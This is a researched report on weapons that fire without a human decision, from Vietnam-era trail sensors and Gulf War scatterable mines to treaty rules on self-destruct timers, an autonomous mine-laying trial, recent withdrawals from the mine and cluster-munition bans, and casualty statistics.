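| What did a human know when it fired? | Nothing about the victim; a nearby sensor might report the bang afterwards | That trucks were probably in a zone, unless a pilot had seen them |

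### Decoys and the count of destroyed trucks

The JASON scientists expected North Vietnam to deceive the sensors. It could drive one truck up and down a road, run parked engines near the microphones, or use sensors as bait to draw aircraft towards hidden guns. The Air & Space Forces Association reports that the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool a detector that responded to human sweat and urine. These tricks produced activations that looked to an officer in Thailand like a convoy or a group of soldiers, and he had no independent way to check them unless a pilot went to look.

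Assessing the damage raised a similar problem. Planners intended the last sensors in a group to count the vehicles that drove on after an attack. But a truck that stopped under the trees with its engine off would be as silent as a destroyed one, so a low count could make a failed strike look successful.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. The published totals do not separate trucks found by Igloo White from those found in other ways. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective aircraft against trucks, found most of its targets with its own night-vision and engine-detecting equipment.

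Other parts of the US government doubted the totals. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most officials discounted them by about 30 per cent, and that the latest annual figure was far higher than the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The first discount would reduce the 20,000 trucks claimed for 1970–71 to 14,000, and the second would reduce them to 5,000.

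Neither discount was based on a count of wrecked trucks, and the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, calls the intelligence agencies' formula arbitrary. It also cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies. Mark thought this justified using the claims as a starting point, but he did not treat it as proof. The match is weak evidence because a country also imports trucks to expand its fleet and to replace those that wear out on bad roads. The range from 5,000 to 20,000 therefore reflects how little the Air Force could establish about the results of its strikes.

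Nalty concludes that the bombing campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy, and blames the jungle, North Vietnamese resilience, the limits of the technology and poor information about the trail. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected. Gatlin partly defends the sensors' performance in their first winter, when pilots could already see more trucks than they could attack and had little use for extra reports. He thought the system might do better where targets were scarce.

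### Harm to civilians

Neither the 1966 proposal nor Gatlin's report counts the civilians hurt by Gravel or Dragontooth, so the scale of that harm is uncertain. The planners knew civilians would be at risk. Deitchman and colleagues called the zone against people on foot virtually unpopulated, but their upper estimate for the region was about 20 people per square mile. At that density, a zone of 100 by 20 kilometres could hold up to about 15,000 people. The true number was probably lower, since many villages were already deserted.

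The scientists noted that local villagers carried supplies along the trail as porters, either for pay or because North Vietnamese forces made them. They predicted that commanders might send porters ahead of the troops to clear a path through the mines. They discussed this as a countermeasure, and remarked that it would make porters flee and become harder to recruit. A Gravel mine could not distinguish a forced porter from a soldier. Even the button bomblet was harmless only to "a shod foot", in the proposal's words, so it could injure people who walked barefoot.

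There is much better evidence of lasting danger from cluster bomblets, a different weapon that many states have since banned by treaty. Aircraft dropped them over a chosen area to explode during the attack, but some failed to go off and later killed or injured people who disturbed them. Fenix Insight's *Analysis of submunitions in Lao PDR* cites an estimate of 270 million dropped on Laos during the war, a total that includes far more than the strikes prompted by Igloo White. HALO's *The Last Cluster Bomb* (2023) reports that the mine-clearance charity's teams found bomblets from the final American raid, on 22 February 1973, fifty years later.

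## Mines that destroy themselves: the 1991 Gulf War and the rules on timers

The planners of the Laos campaign had relied on damp to disable some of their mines. Since 1970 the United States has instead built self-destruct timers into its scatterable mines, which aircraft, artillery or vehicles spread in large numbers. American forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The fullest public account of the results is *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

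### How the timer works

Gator is a cluster bomb that opens in the air. The Air Force version releases 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines, and the Navy version releases 45 and 15. Howitzers fire Remote Anti-Armor Mine (RAAM) shells, which hold nine anti-tank mines each, and Area Denial Artillery Munition (ADAM) shells, which hold 36 anti-personnel mines each. Volcano is a dispenser, mounted on a truck or helicopter, that shoots mines out of canisters holding six each. All these mines lie on the surface.

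The anti-tank mines fire when a sensor detects the magnetic disturbance from a vehicle. The anti-personnel mines throw out trip wires when they land. Their main purpose is to stop enemy soldiers from walking in and disarming the anti-tank mines.

Most of these mines are set to self-destruct within 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Each needs two signals to arm, a physical one, such as the spin of the shell, and an electronic one that also starts the timer. After a delay for the mine to settle, it tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and explodes at once. The others stay live until something sets them off or they self-destruct, which happens during the last fifth of the set period. A four-hour mine may therefore self-destruct at any time after 3 hours 12 minutes, and a 15-day mine at any time after day 12.

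Self-deactivation is the backup for a mine that fails to destroy itself. The mine's battery should run down within 120 days of laying, but the explosive remains.

The Department of Defense told GAO that only one mine in 10,000 fails to self-destruct, and that the battery backup is even more reliable. It based this on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines. That result makes a true failure rate above about one in 22,000 unlikely under proving-ground conditions. But according to the Army's 1998 field manual, 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is at least 200 times the claimed rate. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of failure, because a mine that explodes late has not worked as intended but leaves no live mine behind.

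### The mines and their results in 1991

US forces took more than 2.2 million land mines to the Gulf and reported using 117,634, all of them with timers. Of these, 116,770 were Gator mines, which aircraft dropped on Al Jaber airbase in Kuwait, along the flanks of American units, and around bridges and culverts in Iraq where Scud launchers might hide. The Marines fired the other 864 from artillery to strengthen a defensive position near Al Jaber. Commanders did not need special permission from the highest level to use mines, and a senior commander told GAO that they could use them wherever they saw a tactical advantage.

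GAO asked the services for evidence that these mines had killed Iraqi soldiers, destroyed vehicles or hindered movement, and none could produce any. GAO therefore called the effect unknown. The mines may still have had some effect, since a driver who takes another road to avoid a minefield leaves no wreck to count. Records were also poor, and the headquarters that had directed the war had kept none.

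The figures for American casualties are more detailed but hard to interpret. The war killed or injured 1,364 Americans. The services attributed 81 of these casualties to land mines: 35 to Iraqi mines, 46 to mines of unidentified type and none to American mines. Unexploded American cluster bomblets, which had no timers, accounted for another 80, and unidentified ordnance for 16.

The figure of zero casualties from American mines is uncertain. Casualty reports used "mine" and "cluster munition" interchangeably. One document says a soldier hit a trip wire attached to a mine, while another says the same soldier stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb. A Pentagon paper on lessons from the war called casualties from friendly minefields a "major problem", and an Army report linked deaths to the failure to mark dangerous areas, including Gator minefields. As GAO quotes them, neither identifies a particular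 soldier killed by an American mine. GAO concluded that American mines might have caused some of the unexplained casualties, but that there was no way to know.

### Nearly 2,000 duds in one part of Kuwait

After the war, Kuwait's government divided the battlefield into seven sectors for clearance. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company, took the sector of about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber, with more than 500 staff, about 150 of them retired US military disposal experts. The company reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 of all the mines that US forces used in Kuwait and Iraq should have failed to do so.

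In a letter of September 2002, the Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. Its best example was that the company reported 746 RAAM duds, when US forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines. GAO could not explain the discrepancy. The company had labelled these duds M75, the designation of a different anti-tank mine that US forces said they had not used. The ADAM figures look almost as odd, because the company found 185 duds and the Marines reported firing 432 mines, which would mean a failure rate of at least 43 per cent. Either the company misidentified many mines, or the Marines fired more than they recorded, or the mines worked very badly.

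Even with both artillery types excluded, there were still 1,046 duds from the 116,770 Gators dropped, or 0.9 per cent, which is about 90 times the claimed rate. If the identifications are right, this is a minimum, because many Gators fell in Iraq or in other sectors. Anti-personnel Gators had a higher dud rate than anti-tank ones, with 841 duds from 27,535 mines compared with 205 from 89,235.

In its letter, the Department also said that it saw no evidence that American mines had caused any of the unexplained casualties, and that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and drawn too much from a single war. GAO accepted that its study was not a general verdict on land mines. It defended the dud count by noting that the Department had offered no figures of its own, and that an Army study had used the same company's data in 1996 to estimate the cost of clearing battlefields. The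 Pentagon's manager for mine programmes had visited the clearance and thought the company's records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid the company by area cleared, so it gained nothing by exaggerating the count. But GAO did not examine the company's underlying evidence. The count is a poor guide to which type of mine failed, but it is hard to dismiss as a sign that far more than 12 mines did.

Later Army tests also found problems. A study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines above 7 per cent for the short-lived version and above 10 per cent for the long-lived one. In a test of 564 Volcano mines, 66 failed, but only one was a hazardous dud, meaning it could still explode. Another 24 had never armed. A minefield with a high dud rate can therefore be weak without staying dangerous.

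Ground conditions cause some failures. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, and reliability falls on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. In the Gulf, Marines found that blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface.

The battery backup did not make the duds safe to handle. Members of the clearance teams told GAO they thought they had seen Gator duds explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, and guessed the desert heat was responsible. By then the batteries should have been dead for many months. Disposal experts normally leave a Gator dud alone for 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then blow it up from a distance. These mines were still a small part of the danger in the sector, where the company destroyed about 350,000 land mines of all kinds.

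### American units in American minefields

The timers were supposed to let an army lay mines and cross the same ground soon afterwards. That works only if the advancing troops know where the mines are and when they will self-destruct. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later found themselves in minefields they hadn't known about. A Pentagon fact sheet described the locations and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain and pass to ground component commanders".

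Some commanders became reluctant to use mines anywhere their own side might have to go. They also feared older mines without timers, though US forces used none, and cluster bomblets, which caused the best-documented delay. The 1st Cavalry Division's tanks could drive over a 20-mile stretch strewn with unexploded bomblets, but its supply trucks could not, and disposal teams needed about five days to open a two-lane path. The study describes no comparable delay from Gator mines, so the evidence that timed mines slowed the American advance rests mainly on commanders' fears and general statements in after-action reports.

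Those reports also recommended a way to switch scatterable mines off and on again, so that commanders could keep a minefield for longer and open lanes through it for their own troops. One American system, a portable box of 21 mines called the Modular Pack Mine System, already had a remote control that let an operator prolong the mines' life or destroy them early. US forces had the system available in 1991 but laid no mines with it.

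### The treaty rules of 1980 and 1996

Protocol II to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contained the first treaty rules written for scatterable mines, which it called "remotely delivered". It allowed them only in an area that was a military objective or contained one. The army using them had to either be able to record their location accurately or fit each mine with a mechanism, such as a timer or a remote control, that made it harmless once it had served its military purpose. The protocol did not limit how long the mines could stay active or how often the mechanism could fail. The United States ratified the convention only in 1995, so these rules did not bind it as a treaty during the Gulf War.

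The revised text, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, replaced the choice with separate duties and extended the rules to civil wars. It came into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register entry *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

Article 6 now prohibits the use of remotely delivered mines unless the user records them. The record must include the coordinates of the estimated mined area, usually of its corners, the number and type of mines, the date and time of laying, and the timer setting. When feasible, the user must also mark the area on the ground. An air force that repeated the unrecorded Gator missions of 1991 would break this rule.

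The duty to warn is weaker. The user must give effective advance warning of any delivery that may affect civilians "unless circumstances do not permit", which gives an army that wants surprise an easy excuse not to warn. The 1907 convention on sea mines made a similar allowance for military needs.

The Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Both limits apply to how the manufacturer designs and builds the mine, so a mine that passed its tests and then failed in soft sand might still comply. For mines they already owned, states could postpone these requirements for up to nine years after the protocol came into force. Belarus made a declaration under this clause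 in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

The rules for anti-vehicle mines are much weaker. If remotely delivered, these mines must have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves and a self-deactivation backup, but only "to the extent feasible". The protocol sets no time limit or maximum failure rate for them. They may stay active as long as they serve the military purpose for which the army laid them, and in practice the army decides when that purpose ends. About three-quarters of the Gators dropped in 1991 were anti-tank mines, which would fall under these weaker rules today.

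The distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines also favours the user. The protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of a person. Austria declared in 1998 that it understood the word "primarily" to exclude an anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with the mine. Such a mine can kill a person who tries to move it, but the numerical limits do not apply to it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they have timers.

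In a further exception, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* does not count mines as remotely delivered if a system on land delivers them from less than 500 metres away and the user follows the protocol's other rules. A Volcano dispenser on a truck qualifies because it throws its mines only tens of metres, but the same dispenser on a helicopter does not. The exception makes little difference for anti-personnel mines, because those laid from the ground must meet the same numerical limits unless the army fences and guards the area. For anti-vehicle mines, it removes even the duty to fit a timer where feasible. The general rules on indiscriminate use, precautions, records and clearance still apply.

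### A field of 960 mines

A full Volcano load is 960 mines. If all of them were anti-personnel mines that only just met the limits in the Technical Annex, 10 per cent, or 96 mines, could fail to destroy themselves and still be live after 30 days. After 120 days, one in 1,000 could still work, which is about one mine in the whole field.

Failure rates from tests, manuals and the Kuwaiti clearance give quite different numbers for a field of the same size:

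| Basis for the failure rate | Rate | Mines left from 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense claim | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Hazardous duds in the Volcano test (1 of 564) | 0.2% | 2 |
| Gator duds in one Kuwaiti sector, against all Gators dropped | 0.9% | 9 |
| All American mine duds in that sector, against all mines used | 1.7% | 16 |
| Army field manual of 1998 | 2–5% | 19–48 |
| Treaty limit after 30 days | 10% | 96 |

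The treaty's 30-day limit allows a failure rate 1,000 times higher than the one the Pentagon claims. A field of 960 mines with 16 duds would easily meet it. The Kuwaiti count could show a breach only of the 120-day limit, and only if an inspector knew how many of the duds still worked as mines. The clearance teams sensibly treated every dud as dangerous because they had to approach them, but that does not show how many still worked.

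In a real Volcano load, the numerical limits would cover only the anti-personnel mines. One type of canister holds five anti-tank mines and one anti-personnel mine, so a full load has 800 anti-tank mines and 160 anti-personnel mines. Under the limits, 16 of the anti-personnel mines could remain after 30 days. Another type of canister holds six anti-tank mines, and a field made entirely from these canisters has no numerical limit.

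Multiplying the number of live mines by the days they stay live gives a rough measure of the danger. A field of 960 mines set to four hours produces at most 160 mine-days. If 16 of them fail and stay live until their batteries die at 120 days, they add 1,920 mine-days, or 12 times the danger the commander planned. With a 15-day setting, the planned danger is 14,400 mine-days, and the same 16 failures add only about 12 per cent. Reliability therefore matters most for short settings, because with long ones most of the danger comes from mines that work as designed. Even an unreliable timer greatly reduces the danger, since the same field without timers would produce about 3.5 million mine-days in ten years if nothing set the mines off and nobody cleared them.

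### Laying mines without a crew

The US Army demonstrated a Volcano mine dispenser on a driverless truck at Camp Grayling, Michigan, on 19 May 2026 and announced the results on 7 July. The system, a joint project with Britain, can lay up to 960 mines in a strip about 120 metres by 1,100 metres, or roughly one mine for every 140 square metres. *Warfighter milestone* (Chambers 2026), the Army's own account, describes two trials. In the first, four soldiers fired the canisters by remote control; *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson 2026) reported that these canisters were inert. In the second, the system laid two minefields in separate places at the same time, with "no human interference necessary".

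With a crewed Volcano, engineers drive along the planned line and activate the system by commanding the dispenser to start. In the remote-control trial, soldiers gave that command from a distance. In the autonomous trial, no soldier drove the trucks and, if the Army's description is complete, none gave the command to start dispensing at the site. In that case, the last human act was the order that sent the trucks out with a location and a plan. Chambers does not explain whether a soldier had to confirm that order before the first canister fired.

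No one decides when a mine fires at a person or vehicle, whether or not the Volcano that laid it has a crew. Without a crew, the commander still chooses the area and the designers still set the target profile. The mines still run on their timers, no one has announced a means of recalling them, and no one knows who is standing beside a mine when it goes off. But the Army loses an engineer who can look at the ground in the last seconds before the mines are laid, see a family on the road or a friendly patrol, and not press the switch. A camera and a remote operator could preserve some of that check, but laying two fields at once would divide the operator's attention.

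The Army intends the change to keep engineers away from the front line, where a slow truck full of mines is an obvious target. The system also automatically logs each minefield's coordinates and puts them on the shared map that American units use, which directly addresses the worst failure of 1991. Civilians do not have the map, so this would not by itself warn them. The Army planned more realistic trials at Fort Irwin in California from 13 July, as a step from prototype to operational testing.

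### Can a timer replace recall?

A timer has a clear advantage over a remote control because it needs no operator. It works even if the enemy jams the radio, the unit that laid the mines has retreated, or its officers are dead and their maps burnt. Unlike the duty to clear sea mines under the 1907 convention, it does not depend on anyone's diligence after the war. This may be why the 1996 text requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct, whereas the 1980 text allowed a remote control instead.

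The weakness of a timer is that someone must set it before knowing how the battle will go. If a commander sets 15 days and the enemy withdraws on the second, the mines threaten anyone who comes along for up to 13 more days. It is legally disputed whether the commander's original judgement can still justify an explosion then. If he sets four hours and the enemy arrives in the fifth, he has to lay the minefield again. Commanders who fear that the mines will expire too soon have a reason to choose the longest setting, which leaves civilians with most of the risk.

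*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army War College paper by a serving colonel, counts awareness of the situation and the ability to intervene among the elements of meaningful human control. A timed mine provides neither while it is live. Bell would permit limited autonomous action where communications fail, but only under strict conditions that people set beforehand. A short timer fits that description reasonably well if the mines are also placed where few civilians go.

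An engineer armed the mine on the footpath on Monday, and a farmer stepped on it that Thursday. A 48-hour timer would almost certainly have destroyed the mine by Wednesday, before the farmer reached it, but with a 15-day timer it would still have been live on Thursday, as designed. A remote control could have saved him in either case, but only if somebody had remembered the mine when the fighting moved away on Wednesday.

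## The treaties that ban mines and cluster munitions, and the states leaving them

Timers limit how long a mine stays dangerous, but most governments have decided that this is not enough for anti-personnel mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring them, with or without timers. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. Both treaties still allow some weapons that fire without a human decision. Five European states have left one or both treaties since the start of 2025.

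### Where the Mine Ban Treaty draws its line

The treaty grew out of frustration with the rules on timers that governments had agreed in May 1996. According to a history published by the United Nations (2010), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa that October by calling on governments to negotiate and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria already had a draft and sent it worldwide in November. Governments adopted the final text in Oslo in September 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999.

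The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off, so the same explosive can be lawful or unlawful. The treaty allows a soldier to fire a directional mine at an enemy patrol by pressing a switch. If he connects that mine to a tripwire and leaves, the treaty bans it, because whoever walks into the wire sets it off. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles fall outside the definition, however long they stay buried.

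### Anti-handling devices and sensitive fuzes

Article 2 of the treaty is narrower than commentators suggest when they claim, as they sometimes do, that the treaty permits every anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* reproduces the wording, which covers mines "designed" for a vehicle "as opposed to a person" to set off, if they also have anti-handling devices. These mines "are not considered anti-personnel mines as a result of being so equipped".

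Adding an anti-handling device therefore does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel one, though the mine may still count as anti-personnel for some other reason. Article 2 defines the device as one that activates when somebody tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". That definition covers a soldier lifting the mine but not a child tripping over it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition that publishes Landmine Monitor, has argued since the Oslo negotiations that the treaty bans an anti-vehicle mine if a person can set it off unintentionally.

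The device must also be part of the mine, attached or linked to it, or placed under it. A separate mine lying nearby does not qualify, which rules out the anti-personnel mines that Gator and Volcano scatter with anti-tank mines. In Oslo, the United States tried to keep these mixed systems, but the other delegations refused.

Sensitive fuzes raise the same problem in mines that have no anti-handling device. Some anti-vehicle mines fire when something pulls a tripwire or tilts an upright rod. They are meant for tanks, but a person on foot can do either. The ICBL regards a mine as anti-personnel if a person's ordinary contact sets it off. Some member governments go by the mine's purpose instead, relying on the word "designed", and prefer to deal with all anti-vehicle mines under the CCW. The drafters left out "primarily", which the 1996 protocol puts before "designed", and this favours the ICBL's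 reading. But they included no weight threshold or fuze test, and set up no tribunal to settle the matter.

Mines that appeared near the Iranian city of Shiraz in March 2026 show how much the ban leaves out. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that three weapons experts told Bellingcat, an investigative group, that the devices in published images looked like BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank mines in Gator. Iranian state media reported that some exploded after people handled them, and that several people died. CBS could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment.

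The United States belongs to neither treaty, and even if it joined both, they probably would not cover these mines. The mines respond to vehicles, so the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover them on the narrower reading. Gator is a cluster bomb, but Article 1(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in the text held by the United Nations, excludes all mines.

### The argument over self-destructing mines

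During the negotiations Canada tried to win over governments that opposed a total ban, especially the United States, by proposing a short general convention with four separate protocols on production, stockpiling, transfer and use. Supporters of a total ban objected that each state would accept only the prohibitions that suited its army. They raised a similar objection to an exception for self-destructing mines, arguing that rich armies would keep their mines and armies that could not afford timers would have little reason to give up theirs.

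They also objected to the mine itself. In its guide to the treaty, the ICRC calls anti-personnel mines indiscriminate once they are in place. A timer limits how long a mine is live, but it does not protect a farmer who arrives during that time.

American officials have focused on the danger mines pose after a war. Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon official, argued when announcing a new policy in January 2020 that mines let outnumbered troops deny ground temporarily and steer an enemy's movement. He said self-destruction and self-deactivation would keep the mines from threatening civilians once the conflict ended. The Pentagon estimated a six-in-a-million chance that an American mine would still be active after its set period. At that rate, about 174 full Volcano loads would leave one live mine.

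The duds in Kuwait give reason to doubt this figure, because the Pentagon's claim about self-destruction alone matched the count there so poorly. They do not directly refute it, because the figure allows for both safety mechanisms and many of those duds may have had dead batteries.

The two sides disagree about the hours or days when a timed mine works as intended; neither defends mines that last for decades. Juan Carlos Ruan, the head of the treaty's secretariat, responded to the 2020 policy by saying there is "no such thing as responsible use of anti-personnel mines". That is too sweeping for a four-hour minefield in an empty desert. The American argument is weakest where people live, because even a mine with a reliable timer can harm anyone who walks past before the timer runs out.

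### Five conditions for a lawful sensor-fuzed munition

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in 2008, contains the kind of technical exception that the mine negotiators rejected. Article 2(2), in the text published by the Parliament of Australia, defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. Paragraph (c) excludes any munition that meets all five of its conditions, which are meant "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

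It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, while an ordinary cluster bomb may hold hundreds. The lower number limits the area that one bomb or shell can affect.

Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kg. This rules out the small bomblets that have killed so many people in Laos.

Each submunition must be "designed to detect and engage a single target object". This is the only condition about targeting, and it concerns what the designers intended. It sets no standard of accuracy and does not require the sensor to tell a tank from a bus. The general law on attacks still forbids firing such a weapon indiscriminately.

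Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The article sets no time limit or maximum failure rate for either, unlike the Technical Annex to the 1996 mines protocol. None of the five conditions mentions a human operator or limits how long the submunition may search.

In practice the search is short. A typical artillery shell opens above a place where the gunners expect vehicles and releases two submunitions. Each spins as it falls, with its sensor angled downward, so that it scans the ground in a shrinking spiral. If the sensor points 30 degrees from the vertical and starts scanning at a height of 150 metres, its widest circle has a radius of about 87 metres and encloses some 2.4 hectares, about one seven-thousandth of the area that a CAPTOR mine threatened. If the readings match a vehicle, an explosive charge drives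 a slug of metal down through its roof. If nothing matches, the submunition is supposed to destroy itself.

The American CBU-105 bomb works in a similar way but fails the first condition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*, it releases ten canisters that each carry four copper disks, and laser and infrared sensors find the target. The bomb has too many submunitions whether one counts the ten canisters or the 40 disks. In April 2003 American B-52s dropped six of these bombs, with 240 disks in total, to stop an Iraqi tank column, according to a Central Command statement in Space Daily.

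The US Army also fired an artillery shell called SADARM in that war, with two submunitions in each shell. StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2003), from a military news site, reports that one battalion destroyed 48 vehicles with 108 shells, or about one vehicle for every four or five submunitions. It also says nobody had found any duds, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a survey of the ground. Ordinary cluster munitions did far more lasting damage in Iraq, where Human Rights Watch documented hundreds of casualties from them and found that duds went on killing people for months.

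European governments have supplied Ukraine with SADARM-type shells since 2022. Video clips of hits show that the sensors can find a vehicle, but the clips leave out the misses. Calculating a hit rate would require a count of every shell fired and every dud.

Both weapons in the table below are lawful under the two treaties, and no human decides on the engagement in either case.

| Question | Hand-laid anti-vehicle mine without a timer | Exempt sensor-fuzed shell |
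|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | The commander who had it laid | The commander who ordered the shell fired |
| Who chose the target profile? | The designers: usually weight or magnetism | The designers: usually heat and a radar signature |
| How long does it stay live? | Until something sets it off, someone clears it or it decays | Seconds, if the self-destruct mechanism works |
| Can anyone recall it? | Only by coming back to lift it | No |
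| What does a human know when it fires? | Nothing about the vehicle | That vehicles were probably there when the gun fired |

### Five withdrawals and a declared suspension

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Its government argued that it needed every available means of deterring Russia, which had never joined and was using cluster munitions in Ukraine.

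The Mine Ban Treaty lost its first members soon afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes them as citing the "security situation in our region".

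At least 22 member states expressed deep concern, as did the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates. In Poland, the argument was partly about evidence. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), said the Polish government had appealed to Ukraine's experience without producing any data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops. According to the same report, military experts credit a series of defensive barriers instead. Mines may have been part of those barriers, so they may still have contributed. GAO found a similar gap in the evidence after the Gulf War, when the American services could not show what their mines had achieved.

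Two of the five have announced plans to acquire or produce large numbers of mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Poland's planned total is more than a quarter of the 55 million mines that treaty members have destroyed from their stockpiles.

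Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch dated the announcement to 21 July in its 2025 account, but to 18 July in *Landmines* (2026).

Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful, and the treaty's text strongly supports that view. The ban applies "under any circumstances", and a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is in an armed conflict. This restriction would be pointless if states could suspend the treaty during a war. Several states have lodged objections with the United Nations.

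Ukraine nevertheless faces military pressure from Russia, which never joined the treaty, has mined vast areas of the country and has used modified commercial drones to scatter anti-personnel mines around the city of Kherson. Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine now uses and produces mines too, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped types. The United States also supplied some. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that President Biden changed his own policy to allow the transfer, and that his defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, justified it by citing Ukraine's need to slow Russian advances.

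### American policy since December 2025

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president. According to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, President Obama ended production of the mines in 2014 and limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. President Trump lifted those restrictions in 2020, and President Biden restored the geographic limit in 2022.

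On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden rules in a memorandum of the Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense. He ordered a review within 90 days, by 2 March 2026, and issued an interim policy that applies until he signs a new one. No replacement appears to have become public by late November 2026.

The interim policy has no geographic limits. The senior commander for a region may authorise mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and informs the Secretary afterwards. Every mine, including anti-vehicle mines, must have a self-destruct mechanism that works within 30 days and a self-deactivation backup. On this point the American policy is stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty, which lets its members lay anti-vehicle mines that last for decades. The policy sets no maximum failure rate, but it requires the services to monitor the reliability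 of their stocks.

It also encourages them to buy systems that operators can activate remotely when a threat is near and switch off when it has passed. Commanders cannot switch off Gator mines in this way. These systems are optional, however, and commanders may keep using mines that have only a timer. Amnesty International USA objected that the change would expose more civilians to harm and weaken the prohibition.

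### What the casualty figures can show

Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, published on 24 November, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. The casualties occurred in at least 54 countries and territories, 39 of them members of the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the ICBL and contributed to the report, attributed the total partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

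The total is broader than that description suggests, because it includes casualties from anti-vehicle mines, improvised mines, cluster duds and other unexploded ordnance. It therefore doesn't show how many casualties were caused by the weapons the treaty bans. It is also incomplete, and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026) reports that the ICBL concedes the true number is probably higher. The count also depends on which sources are available. For Myanmar, the country with the most casualties, Landmine Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) relied on a single source in June because the Monitor's usual data from several sources were not yet ready.

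Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known, according to Yeni Şafak's *Landmines, war remnants kill or injure nearly 7,000 in 2025* (2026). Human Rights Watch describes the 5,078 civilians as 84 per cent of all recorded casualties, but they make up 73 per cent of the total of 6,929. Children made up half of the civilians whose age was known.

Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty, accounted for half of all casualties. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are laying mines. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half to 1,602, mainly because people went home after the Assad government fell. Syria must therefore account for at least 534 of the worldwide increase of 659 from the 6,270 casualties recorded for 2024. Since most of the increase came from people returning to old battlefields in Syria, it is poor evidence that the treaty is failing.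 The five withdrawals explain none of it, because the earliest took effect four days before the end of 2025.

The figures are not proof that the treaty works, either. Recorded casualties since 1999 average about 6,400 a year, slightly fewer than in 2025, but both the recording and the wars have changed. Countries may also join because they are already heavily mined, in which case members would have many casualties whatever the treaty achieved.

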